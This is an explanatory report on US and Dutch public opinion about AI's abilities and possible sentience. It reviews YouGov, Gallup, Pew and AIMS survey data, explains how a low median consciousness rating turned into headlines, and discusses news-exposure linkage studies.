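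### How beliefs compare with what AI can do

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is only part of an accurate view of their abilities. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens to compare AI with people for *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*.

| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
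| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |
| Thinking, compared with the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, compared with the average college professor | 30% | 29% |

The public gave AI its clearest lead on factual questions, the subject of most stories about AI errors. If those stories had persuaded people that AI is generally incompetent, its rating should have suffered most on these questions. The lead might have been larger without such coverage, but people evidently don't think that a system that sometimes invents facts must know less than they do.

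They are right, since a current chatbot can answer factual questions in far more subjects than any one person. But comparing it with the average person misses one way it is unreliable. Most people asked for a legal precedent would say they don't know one, while a chatbot may invent one. Even with web search, the best system that Fan and colleagues tested often made unsupported claims. A person could therefore be right that AI knows more than people and still rely on it too much.

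Public beliefs about AI's reasoning lagged behind what it could do. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Ten months later, Americans who said that AI thinks better than the average computer programmer outnumbered those who said it thinks worse by only two percentage points. A contest tests only part of a programmer's job, and some respondents may have taken "thinking" to require a mind. The separate question about complex reasoning avoids that ambiguity, and only a third of Americans put AI ahead on it.

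The gap widened on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard tasks. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is evidence against the common view that AI lacks creativity, at least in mathematics. YouGov ran its survey in July, before the proof was released, so some respondents may have changed their minds since.

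AI is also improving quickly at paid work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

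YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot* (2026) reports on a June poll in which 56 percent of US workers said that AI probably or definitely could not do other people's jobs as well as they do, while 29 percent said it probably or definitely could. The majority view is still defensible, since the best agent fell short on most of the freelance projects and a job usually involves more than a series of projects. But an opinion formed in late 2025, when agents failed almost all of the projects, would now be badly out of date.

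Americans' opinion of AI's abilities has risen only slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that they still rated AI below people on every task asked about in both 2023 and 2026. The share who said it was worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of this shift was toward saying that AI does the task about as well as people. Ratings of AI's abilities improved somewhat even though the share who said that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent between 2025 and 2026, so falling approval of AI does not show that the public thinks less of its abilities.

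In the June 2025 survey described in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 36 percent of adults said that what they had heard and read made AI a smaller deal than it really is, 21 percent said it made AI a bigger deal, and 36 percent said it was about right. The question doesn't distinguish AI's abilities from its effects, but the answers give little support to the idea that most people think AI is overhyped.

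Americans seem to underrate how well the best AI systems handle difficult reasoning, and some overrate the reliability of chatbots' everyday answers. The same person can make both mistakes, because AI's abilities are uneven in a way that human abilities usually aren't. A mathematician who can prove a famous conjecture rarely invents references, but an AI system can do both. A computer can check an AI system's proof line by line if the proof is written formally, as in OpenAI's formal version of the Unique Games proof, but no equivalent check exists for most questions that people ask a chatbot.

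What people picture when they hear "AI" may also explain part of the gap. In Pew's 2026 survey, 29 percent thought first of chatbots, 8 percent of robots or science fiction, and less than 0.5 percent of AI agents, the kind of system that completes freelance projects. People who judge AI by a free chatbot's answers have seen its errors firsthand but may never have seen what the most capable systems can do.

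## Surveys on whether chatbots have minds

In July 2026, a third of Americans told YouGov that AI thinks better than the average person. A person can believe this and still think AI has no inner life, so researchers who study mind attribution ask directly about feelings and consciousness. Between about a sixth and nine tenths of respondents attribute some sentience or consciousness to current AI, depending on the question. The longest-running US survey on the subject shows little sign that famous stories about chatbots with feelings made this belief more common.

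### Five waves of one survey

The Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to all beings that can feel, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. For each wave, it recruits a new sample of US adults through the polling company Ipsos and weights the answers to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, which ended about six months before The Washington Post published its story on LaMDA.

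*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which respondents say whether they think any robots or AIs that exist today are sentient, answering yes, no or not sure. The survey defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Respondents also say whether they agree with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs".

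| Wave | Respondents | Say some existing AI is sentient | Support the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2021 | 1,232 | 18% | 58% |
| April to June 2023 | 1,169 | 19% | 62% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,099 | 17% | 66% |
| November 2026 | 1,344 | 17% | 69% |

The institute also surveyed 1,151 people in November 2025. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) describes belief in sentient AI as stable since 2021 and gives a margin of error of about three points for each wave.

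The survey's 2021 and 2023 waves were conducted before and after the LaMDA story and Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing. The share of people who said that some AI was sentient rose by about one percentage point between the two waves. Given the sample sizes, the true change could have been between a fall of about two points and a rise of about four. This rules out a large jump, but a four-point rise would still mean about 10 million more adults held this belief.

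Respondents also rated how far existing AIs have mental capacities such as thinking analytically and having feelings. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results with those of 2021 and found nine statistically significant changes after correcting for the number of comparisons. One was an increase in the overall rating of AI's mind, which they attributed to higher ratings of analytical thinking. Ratings of emotions and feelings also rose after 2021, but by 2026 they had fallen back to their 2021 level, even though far more people were using chatbots.

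People who had tried ChatGPT by the spring of 2023 had good reason to think better of AI's analytical abilities, regardless of news coverage, but much weaker grounds for concluding that AI could suffer. It is therefore unsurprising that the two kinds of rating moved differently, as they also did in the advice experiment by Colombatto and colleagues.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

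The share of Americans who held the belief stayed flat across the two waves, which is evidence against a large, lasting, net increase. The surveys can't isolate the effect of any news story. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the waves, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had missed both the news and the product, so if the share had jumped, researchers couldn't have told which was the cause.

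Opposite effects could also have canceled out. The LaMDA article reported both the claim and doubts about it, so some readers might have come to believe that a chatbot was sentient while others stopped believing it. AIMS surveys different people each time and would show no change if the two groups were the same size. An effect could also have faded, since almost a year passed between the LaMDA story and the second wave. Because the question is about any robot or AI, someone who had a sentient robot in mind in 2021 and switched to LaMDA in 2022 would have said yes both times.

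The earliest survey, from late 2021, came before any of these stories and a year before ChatGPT. It found that nearly one in five Americans already thought some AI was sentient. Later coverage of chatbots can't have created that belief, though it may have helped sustain it.

Older stories about AI might have had more influence. In the 2021 data, how often people read or watched material about AI predicted most measures of their moral concern for AI and their forecasts about it, whereas owning a robot or AI device predicted none of them. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that narratives might matter more than devices for public opinion. But people who already find the idea of sentient machines plausible may seek out such material, and the question grouped films, comics and news with academic papers.

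Respondents in 2023 reported significantly more exposure to this material than those in 2021, and rated it significantly more likely that AI would become sentient within 100 years. If coverage changed opinion in that period, it may have made sentient AI seem closer without persuading people that it already existed.

The later waves allow a similar check on the stories about "rogue" models in the summer of 2026. The share of people who said that some AI was sentient was 17 percent in both late 2024 and November 2026. Americans were much more worried about AI by then than in 2021, so they seem able to find AI more threatening without believing that it feels anything.

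### How a low rating became a headline

The best-known figure comes from a much smaller survey. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience on a scale of about 100 points. A third chose the lowest point, which meant that it definitely had none, and the other two-thirds chose a higher one.

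Caviola (2025) notes in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that the median rating was only 16. At least half of the participants therefore gave ChatGPT 16 or less. Since a third gave the minimum, at least a sixth of the sample chose a number above the minimum but no higher than 16, and they all count toward the two-thirds who rated ChatGPT above the minimum.

It is unclear whether a rating of 16 reflects how conscious a respondent thinks ChatGPT is or how likely they think it is to be conscious. The two differ, since someone can think there is a small chance that ChatGPT is conscious without thinking it is slightly conscious. Caviola describes the scale as running from "not at all" to "very much", which suggests an amount of consciousness. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes the ends as absolute confidence that ChatGPT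 was or wasn't conscious, which suggests a probability. Colombatto and Fleming refer to "some possibility" of consciousness in their summary and "varying degrees" of it in their conclusion.

The qualification then disappeared in stages. The University of Waterloo, Colombatto's employer, titled its press release *Is AI Conscious?* and answered "Most people say yes", although the opening sentence kept the words "some degree of consciousness". The university also quoted Colombatto there as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality", which a median of 16 doesn't support.

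Live Science's headline left out the degree of consciousness people attributed to ChatGPT and described the respondents as ChatGPT users rather than US residents. Futurism wrote that two-thirds of people seemed to "erroneously believe that ChatGPT is conscious", and presented this as a finding about ChatGPT's most active users. It also placed the University of Waterloo in England instead of Canada. The most careful account was *Tool or conscious entity?* in Imprint, the university's student newspaper. In it, Colombatto explained that the 67 percent ranged from people who thought ChatGPT had "a little bit of consciousness" to people who thought it was as conscious as a human.

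Scholars also simplified the result. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites it as evidence that chatbots elicit "high attributions of consciousness". In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) writes that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious, even though the paper is largely about the need to interpret such answers carefully.

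A reporter could have used the same data to write "Most people doubt that ChatGPT is conscious". That headline would have been better supported, because at most half of the participants gave a rating above 16, which is below the midpoint. The coverage was a case of framing in Entman's sense, because the choice of cut-off made one aspect of the data stand out and suggested a problem, a gullible public.

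Reports on the 2026 AIMS wave had similar trouble. Gault (2026) wrote in the 404 Media article *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that more than 82 percent of respondents believed "sentient machines" would be harmful to humans, up from 69 percent in 2021, but the survey's questions about harm seem to concern robots and AIs in general. Gault also described artificial general intelligence as "sentient machines", although a system could match human abilities without feeling anything. According to the subheading, the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it. AIMS shows that worry grew while AI use also grew, but not that the heaviest users became the most hostile.

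Headlines of this kind could influence answers to later surveys. Peters suggests that some respondents attribute consciousness to a chatbot because they think that is the expected answer, and reading that most people say yes could strengthen that belief. Nobody appears to have tested this. Any such effect can't have been very large, since Gault reports that almost 70 percent of respondents in 2026 agreed that most people important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings.

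### Probabilities from the public and AI researchers

A survey that asks explicitly for a probability avoids confusing chance with degree. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Participants read that subjective experience means perceiving and feeling things from one's own viewpoint. Some then estimated how likely it was that AI systems had it at various dates.

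| Date | Public, median | AI researchers, median |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The average probabilities for 2024 were 16 percent for the public and 12 percent for the researchers. These were higher than the medians because a minority in each group gave high numbers. The typical member of the public still thought it very unlikely that any AI had experiences. The gap between the public and the researchers was much smaller than readers of the coverage of Colombatto and Fleming would expect.

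The groups differed more about which tasks require a mind. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a human therapist, judge or author of complex books. No listed task got that answer from a majority of the AI researchers. News about AI's abilities could therefore affect beliefs about whether it has a mind. A reader who holds the public's majority view and learns that an AI has written a good novel should conclude either that the AI has experiences or that novels don't require them. The flat AIMS figures suggest that few people have drawn the first conclusion, although AI has become far more capable since 2021.

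Other participants instead named the year by which the probability would reach a given level. For a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 2050 among both the public and the researchers. Participants could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier. In a separate question, the median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25 percent among the public and 10 percent among the researchers.

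### Why the estimates differ

Two further surveys produced especially high figures. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* put Colombatto and Fleming's question to 1,736 people in Poland. In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 South Koreans how likely it was that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was conscious.

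| Survey | Subject | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2024 | Any existing robot or AI | Yes, no or not sure | 17% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues | AI systems in 2024 | Probability | Median 5% |
| Colombatto and Fleming | ChatGPT | About 100 points | 67% above the lowest point, median 16 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | ChatGPT | 1 to 100 | 74% above the lowest point |
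| Kang and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 1 to 5 | 91% above the lowest point |

Much of this spread could come from differences in how the question is asked, even if people's beliefs are the same. Imagine 100 people who rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100. Thirty-three choose 1, 18 choose from 2 to 16, with several at exactly 16, 32 choose from 17 to 50, and 17 go above 50. Sixty-seven people have attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, and the median rating is 16. If the researchers had instead offered yes, no and not sure, and only those above 50 had said yes, 17 percent would have called ChatGPT conscious.

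A short scale further raises the share of respondents who answer above the lowest point. A person with a slight doubt can move from 1 to 2 on a 100-point scale and stay close to "no", but the smallest step on a five-point scale covers a quarter of the range.

The scale doesn't fully explain the South Korean result, because 46 percent of participants chose one of the top two points. Before answering, they had read and rated 99 passages from conversations with the model. Most were under 50, and more than nine in ten had a university degree. Passages in which the model reflected on itself or expressed emotions tended to raise ratings of consciousness, while displays of knowledge tended to lower them. Reporters quoted self-reflective or emotional passages from LaMDA and Bing, so their readers saw a selection likely to make a chatbot seem conscious.

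The effect of such text may still be small. Caviola describes an experiment with Carter Allen in which participants could earn more money by "harming" a version of GPT-4, which then described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 out of 100 beforehand to 15.1 afterward, and many thought the pleas were pretense. A few lines quoted in a newspaper would probably affect people's beliefs less, though a long relationship with a companion chatbot might have a larger effect.

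Comparisons help readers interpret these ratings. A rating of 16 for ChatGPT could look substantial on its own but trivial beside the same person's rating for an insect. Ali Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine Emma, an AI colleague in the year 2200 who seems exactly like a human on a video call and who experts unanimously agree has feelings. Seventy percent of participants still attributed less sentience to Emma than to an ant.

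The surveys also use different definitions. The AIMS definition requires a system to be capable of good or bad experiences. The definition used by Dreksler and colleagues is easier to meet because it also covers plain perception, such as seeing. Yet their survey produced very low estimates, so the definition's wording can't be the main reason other figures are higher.

Answers can change with the question format, even within one questionnaire. In the 2021 AIMS wave, people split between yes, no and not sure when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. Most leaned toward likely when asked to rate the likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years. When asked how many years it would take, most of those who hadn't ruled it out said 20 or fewer. Pauketat and colleagues took this as a sign that context and question wording affect such judgments. Many respondents had probably never considered the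 matter and worked out an answer on the spot.

Saying that a chatbot is conscious is also different from believing it. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the statement, ranging from pretense to delusion. A fan of a companion chatbot might say it to show loyalty to other fans, or while playing along with a fiction. Someone who is unsure might treat chatbots as conscious as a precaution. Only some of these people would act on the claim. The surveys described here rely on what people say, so they record all of these people as giving the same answer. A choice that requires a sacrifice, like giving up money to spare the chatbot in Allen and Caviola's game, would be a better test of conviction.

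Metaphors offer a less direct measure. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative US sample over 12 months. They used language models to score how human-like each metaphor was, and found that the average score rose by 34 percent. The AIMS share stayed flat over roughly the same period. The two results are compatible, because a person can call AI "an assistant" or "a thief" without thinking that it feels anything. The metaphors may reflect how people talk about AI, including phrases picked up from the news, more than whether they believe machines have minds.

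### Support for banning sentient AI

Support for a ban depends even more on how the question is asked. The AIMS figures on a ban leave out everyone who chose "No opinion". If 55 people out of 100 agree with the ban, 25 disagree and 20 have no opinion, the published figure is 69 percent. For belief in sentient AI, the survey keeps the "not sure" answers in the total. In 2024, 17 percent said yes, 45 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure. Leaving out those who were not sure would raise the yes share to 27 percent.

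Two surveys from 2023 found different levels of support for a ban on sentient AI. The main wave, with the statement quoted above, found 62 percent. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues give 69 percent, a figure from a supplementary survey that Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) describe in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* and that Bullock and colleagues later used to study regulation. Support in 2026 was also 69 percent, so a comparison with the supplementary survey would miss the rise from 62 percent.

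Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban. In May 2024, 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. Their scale had a neutral midpoint, which the AIMS scale lacks. Counting only people who took a side would raise support to 43 percent, still far below the 66 percent that AIMS found later that year. However, 41 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31 percent disagreed. People may favor developers choosing not to build sentient AI more than they favor governments forbidding it.

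Support for a ban is also a poor measure of mind attribution. Some supporters may want to prevent AI from suffering, while others may fear what a sentient machine would do to people. The second motive seems to be growing more common. Between 2021 and 2026, support for the ban rose by 11 percentage points, while the share who wanted welfare standards for sentient AI fell from 59 to 51 percent. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14 percent disagreed.

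### Differences between Prolific and national samples

Many researchers who study attitudes to AI recruit people through Prolific, including those who ran the two largest experiments on anthropomorphic wording. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis tested how well this works in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). In late 2024 they gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to the 1,099 people in the national sample. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

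The two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. With so many respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and some of these were small. On a seven-point index of how threatening AI seems, for example, the national sample averaged 4.72 and the Prolific sample 4.47. Other differences were large enough to change a headline about the results.

| Result, late 2024 | National sample | Prolific sample |
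|---|---|---|
| Say some existing AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Say no existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Report no experience with robots or AIs | 48% | 16% |

The last rows are hard to reconcile with the first ones. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it, and Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Yet Prolific users, who had far more experience of AI than the other sample, were less likely to think that any AI was sentient. The link between use and mind attribution within a sample therefore doesn't predict the difference between the two samples.

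Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap could be explained by differences in the samples' measured characteristics. On the 100-point index of mental capacities, the Prolific sample scored about 5 points lower. Based on age, sex, income, politics, experience of AI and similar factors, it should have scored about 2 points higher. That leaves about 7 points unexplained, so researchers can't simply adjust Prolific data to match the country. People who sign up for paid studies on Prolific may differ in ways that nobody has measured. The national sample also came from online panels, and it matches the census only on the characteristics used to balance it.

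An experiment run on Prolific can still be valid. Researchers assign participants to texts at random, so if everyone starts 5 points lower, the difference between the groups stays the same. But the average effect may differ between samples if the text affects some people more than others. Suppose human-like wording raises ratings of AI's mind by 10 points among people who have never talked to an AI and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 3.6 points in the Prolific sample, where 36 percent had never talked to one, and 7.1 points in the national sample.

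In the "Dr. A.I." experiment, wording seemed to affect only inexperienced students, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The null results from Prolific are therefore good evidence about people who already know AI fairly well, but weaker evidence about the rest of the public. Pauketat and colleagues compared the samples' attitudes but did not test whether a text affects the samples differently. Researchers could test this by running the same wording experiment on both.

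## Studies that follow news coverage and opinion together

The AIMS surveys show that belief in sentient AI stayed flat while coverage of chatbots grew, but they can't show what any respondent had read. Linkage studies can partly fill that gap by joining coded coverage to people's reported news use. The most direct test for chatbots is a Dutch study, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025). It found that people exposed to more news about ChatGPT heard of it sooner, but that the tone of the news had no detectable effect on what they thought ChatGPT would do to society.

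### The moral panic account

Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a short period of intense, mostly negative public debate in which people agree on a threat and exaggerate its size. The idea dates from the 1970s and originally concerned crime and groups of people, but scholars have since applied it to technologies such as the social network Myspace. In 2020 Amy Orben described a repeating cycle of technology panics. Worry about a new technology builds up, and politicians respond by funding research. Researchers start from scratch instead of building on work about earlier technologies, and by then another technology has arrived.

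Most versions of this account give the press a leading role, but few researchers have checked whether audiences adopt the views in the news. Critics who say chatbot coverage misled the public make a similar assumption.

According to Dubèl and colleagues, a panic starts when the news first makes a technology seem important and then makes it seem threatening. If this happened with ChatGPT, coverage should have grown and become more negative, and the public should have expected larger and worse effects on society. People whose usual news outlets were the most alarming should have changed their minds the most.

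### How articles became a measure of exposure

The researchers collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by 17 Dutch print and online outlets between January and October 2023. They translated each sentence containing the word "ChatGPT" into English, and software labeled it positive, neutral or negative toward ChatGPT. They then scored each article:

sentiment = share of positive sentences − share of negative sentences

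An article with ten sentences on ChatGPT, of which two are positive and five negative, scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

In the first wave of the survey, people had said how many days in a typical week they used each outlet. The researchers combined these answers with the articles from the four weeks before each later wave:

exposure to sentiment = sum over all outlets of (days per week × number of articles × average sentiment)

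Suppose a woman reads a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week. Over four weeks, the newspaper publishes 12 articles on ChatGPT with an average tone score of −0.3, and the site publishes 20 with an average of 0.1. Her exposure is (5 × 12 × −0.3) + (2 × 20 × 0.1) = −14. Her neighbor reads only the site, every day, so his exposure is 7 × 20 × 0.1 = 14. If tone shapes opinion, her view of ChatGPT should become more negative than his, other things being equal.

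The researchers measured the amount of exposure as the natural logarithm of the total, regardless of sentiment, which keeps a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. The woman scores 4.6 and her neighbor 4.9, so they saw similar amounts of coverage, though its tone was opposite.

When they analyzed opinions, Dubèl and colleagues used separate exposure scores for negative, neutral and positive coverage. They also wanted to measure how much influence the articles attributed to ChatGPT. They found no existing automated measure, so they tried two substitutes: the strength of an article's sentiment in either direction, and the proportion of its words that a dictionary classifies as "strong" or "weak".

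### What happened in the Netherlands in 2023

The survey began with 2,216 people and included questions about ChatGPT from the second wave onward. The table shows how many respondents remained after quality checks. Only respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effects, on seven-point scales.

| Wave | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect on society (7 = large) | Direction of effect (7 = better) |
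|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, January to February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| 3, March to April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| 4, July to August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| 5, September to October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

News use helped predict who learned about ChatGPT. Among people who had not heard of it by the previous wave, the statistical model predicted that 45 percent of those with fairly low news exposure (one standard deviation below average) would now know of it, compared with 54 percent of those with fairly high exposure. The coefficient was 0.10 (p < .001), with controls for education, social media use, attitudes to technology and other characteristics.

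The press showed no clear sign of panic. The number of articles rose early in the year and then fell. Average sentiment stayed about the same, while the share of negative sentences declined and the share of neutral ones grew.

Dubèl and colleagues also concluded that the public came to expect ChatGPT's influence to be smaller and slightly more positive. The averages in the table don't quite support that, because expected influence was higher at the end than at the start, and people were about as pessimistic in the autumn as in January and February.

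The difference arises because the model predicts each rating from the same person's previous one, so it has no predictions for wave 2. Expected influence jumped between waves 2 and 3 and then leveled off, and such a model can show the slowdown as a downward trend (−0.09 per wave). Views of whether ChatGPT would make society better fell and then recovered, which produces an upward trend (0.07).

The early drop of about a quarter of a point came around the time of the stories about Bard's telescope error and Sydney. It may partly reflect a change in who was answering, since 177 people who had only just heard of ChatGPT joined 617 who already knew of it. But if the 617 had kept the earlier average of 3.58, the newcomers would have had to average about 2.4 to produce the drop. That gap would be very large, so some people probably became more pessimistic for a while.

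The researchers then tested whether exposure to particular kinds of coverage predicted a person's rating, controlling for that person's previous rating. The coefficients are in standard deviations.

| Exposure to | Predicted opinion | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sentiment in either direction | Size of effect | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Strong words | Size of effect | −0.06 | 0.06 |
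| Weak words | Size of effect | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Negative coverage | Direction of effect | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Neutral coverage | Direction of effect | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Positive coverage | Direction of effect | 0.04 | 0.03 |

None of these coefficients is statistically significant. Previous ratings mattered far more, with coefficients of 0.52 for size and 0.65 for direction.

### How much the null result rules out

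Based on the standard errors, the effect of positive coverage was probably between −0.02 and 0.10, and the effect of negative coverage between −0.09 and 0.07. Even at the upper limit, a person with much more exposure to positive coverage than average would rate ChatGPT's effect only about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. A large effect from one wave to the next is therefore unlikely, if the exposure scores reflect what people actually read.

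People remember their news habits imperfectly. Scharkow (2019), in *The Reliability and Temporal Stability of Self-reported Media Exposure*, combined earlier studies and estimated a reliability of 0.72 for adults, where 1 would mean no random error. Questions about specific outlets, like those in the Dutch survey, were more reliable than questions about general news use. Random error of that size would make a true effect of 0.10 look like about 0.085, so it can't hide much of an effect by itself. Scharkow also found that differences between people's news habits are very stable over time, so it matters less that the Dutch survey asked about them only once.

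A bigger loss comes from treating use of an outlet as reading its articles about ChatGPT. Someone who opens a news site every day for the football results may never see one. If the exposure scores correlated at only 0.3 with what people actually read, a true effect of 0.10 would appear as 0.03, which this study could not have distinguished from zero. The scores did predict awareness, so they contain some information. But a person can learn that ChatGPT exists from one headline, whereas exposure to a particular tone depends on which articles the person reads.

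Personalized feeds add to the problem, because two people who use the same site may see different stories. *Linking media content and survey data* proposes that people upload the news they see on their phones and answer short questions soon afterward. *Linkage Analysis Revised* reviews similar methods based on tracking software and screen recordings. These methods would be an improvement, though automatic records have faults too. *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys* (Cernat et al., 2024) compared tracking data with survey answers about smartphone use and found very low correlations between the two. Tracking was often, but not always, the better measure.

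Sentiment is also a crude substitute for framing. The software's labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's on 100 sentences (0.78 out of 1), but a negative sentiment label doesn't show whether a sentence made the program look weak or powerful. The method ignored sentences without the word "ChatGPT". If an article named ChatGPT once and then discussed "the chatbot's hallucinations" for ten sentences, only the sentence naming ChatGPT would count. The collection included stories about Bing or Bard only if they mentioned ChatGPT.

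A linkage study compares people who use different outlets. If every Dutch newspaper had reported a chatbot failure in the same way on the same day, the story might have changed everyone's opinion without creating differences between readers of different newspapers. The effect would instead appear as a change in average opinion, and the early drop in optimism might be such a change. But the average would also reflect anything else that reached everyone at once, including the chance to try ChatGPT.

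The models also left out first impressions. They required a previous rating, so they covered only the 1,916 ratings from people who had already heard of ChatGPT by the wave before. News may matter most when people first learn that a product exists, because they have no existing opinion to weigh it against.

As in the AIMS surveys, opposite reactions could have canceled out. *In AI We Trust* (2025), based on a national US survey, reports that the link between news habits and trust in those who manage AI differs significantly between liberals and conservatives.

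The study covers one country in one year, and *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American coverage of AI is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere. Dubèl and colleagues note that they could not test whether the press drives moral panics, because they found none. They also did not ask how accurate or capable people thought ChatGPT was. A person who learned that it invents sources might still expect it to have a large effect on society, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether stories about failures changed perceived capability.

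### An earlier panel study in the United States

A study from before ChatGPT's release did find a link between news use and opinion. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and resurveyed 1,205 of them about six months later. Each time, participants said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (strongly oppose AI) to 4 (strongly support it).

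Among people who started with the same level of support, those who followed technology news more often in March were more supportive by the autumn. Each step up in frequency, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, was associated with 0.10 points more support. The difference between those who followed such news least and those who followed it nearly every day was about 0.3 points. The researchers controlled for age, education, politics, religion and other characteristics.

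Brewer and colleagues think that positive coverage explains the change. They found that 55 percent of 114 stories from major US newspapers and television networks presented AI as a source of social progress and 33 percent as a Pandora's box. But they did not ask which outlets participants used, so they could not check whether those who saw more positive stories changed more. The public's associations with AI also differed from the balance of the news. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 13 percent mentioned something in the Pandora's box category and 9 percent something in the progress category. Another 11 percent mentioned science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

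The link with technology news also depended on how much science fiction people watched. Among those who rarely watched it, predicted support in the autumn was about 2.3 whether or not they followed technology news. Among regular viewers, it was 2.40 for those who didn't follow the news and 2.89 for those who did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favorable news made Hollywood's friendlier machines seem more believable. Including these combinations improved the model's predictions only slightly, and the researchers warn against overinterpreting them.

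The US and Dutch results are less contradictory than they look. The US coefficient is about 0.09 standard deviations, which is within the range of possible effects of positive coverage in the Dutch study. The studies also differ in that Brewer and colleagues measured how often people followed a subject, while Dubèl and colleagues measured the tone of the outlets people usually used.

### Reverse causation

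People's opinions can guide what they read, which can produce a link between news use and opinion even if the news changes no one's mind. For example, someone who already likes AI has a reason to follow technology news. Researchers can't distinguish this from an effect of the news using a survey conducted only once.

Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing people who started with the same level of support, but they measured support with three questions, which may miss real differences. Of two people who both scored 3 in March, the one who reads technology news every day may already have been more enthusiastic, and her September score may simply have come closer to her real view. Or she may have started using AI at work, which could make her both read more about it and like it more. The researchers also measured news use only in March, so they could not test whether support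 for AI led people to read more technology news later.

Reverse causation is less of a threat to the Dutch study's main measure, because hardly anyone chooses a daily newspaper for its coverage of ChatGPT and the articles appeared before people gave their ratings. Readers do choose which articles to open, but the study did not record those choices.

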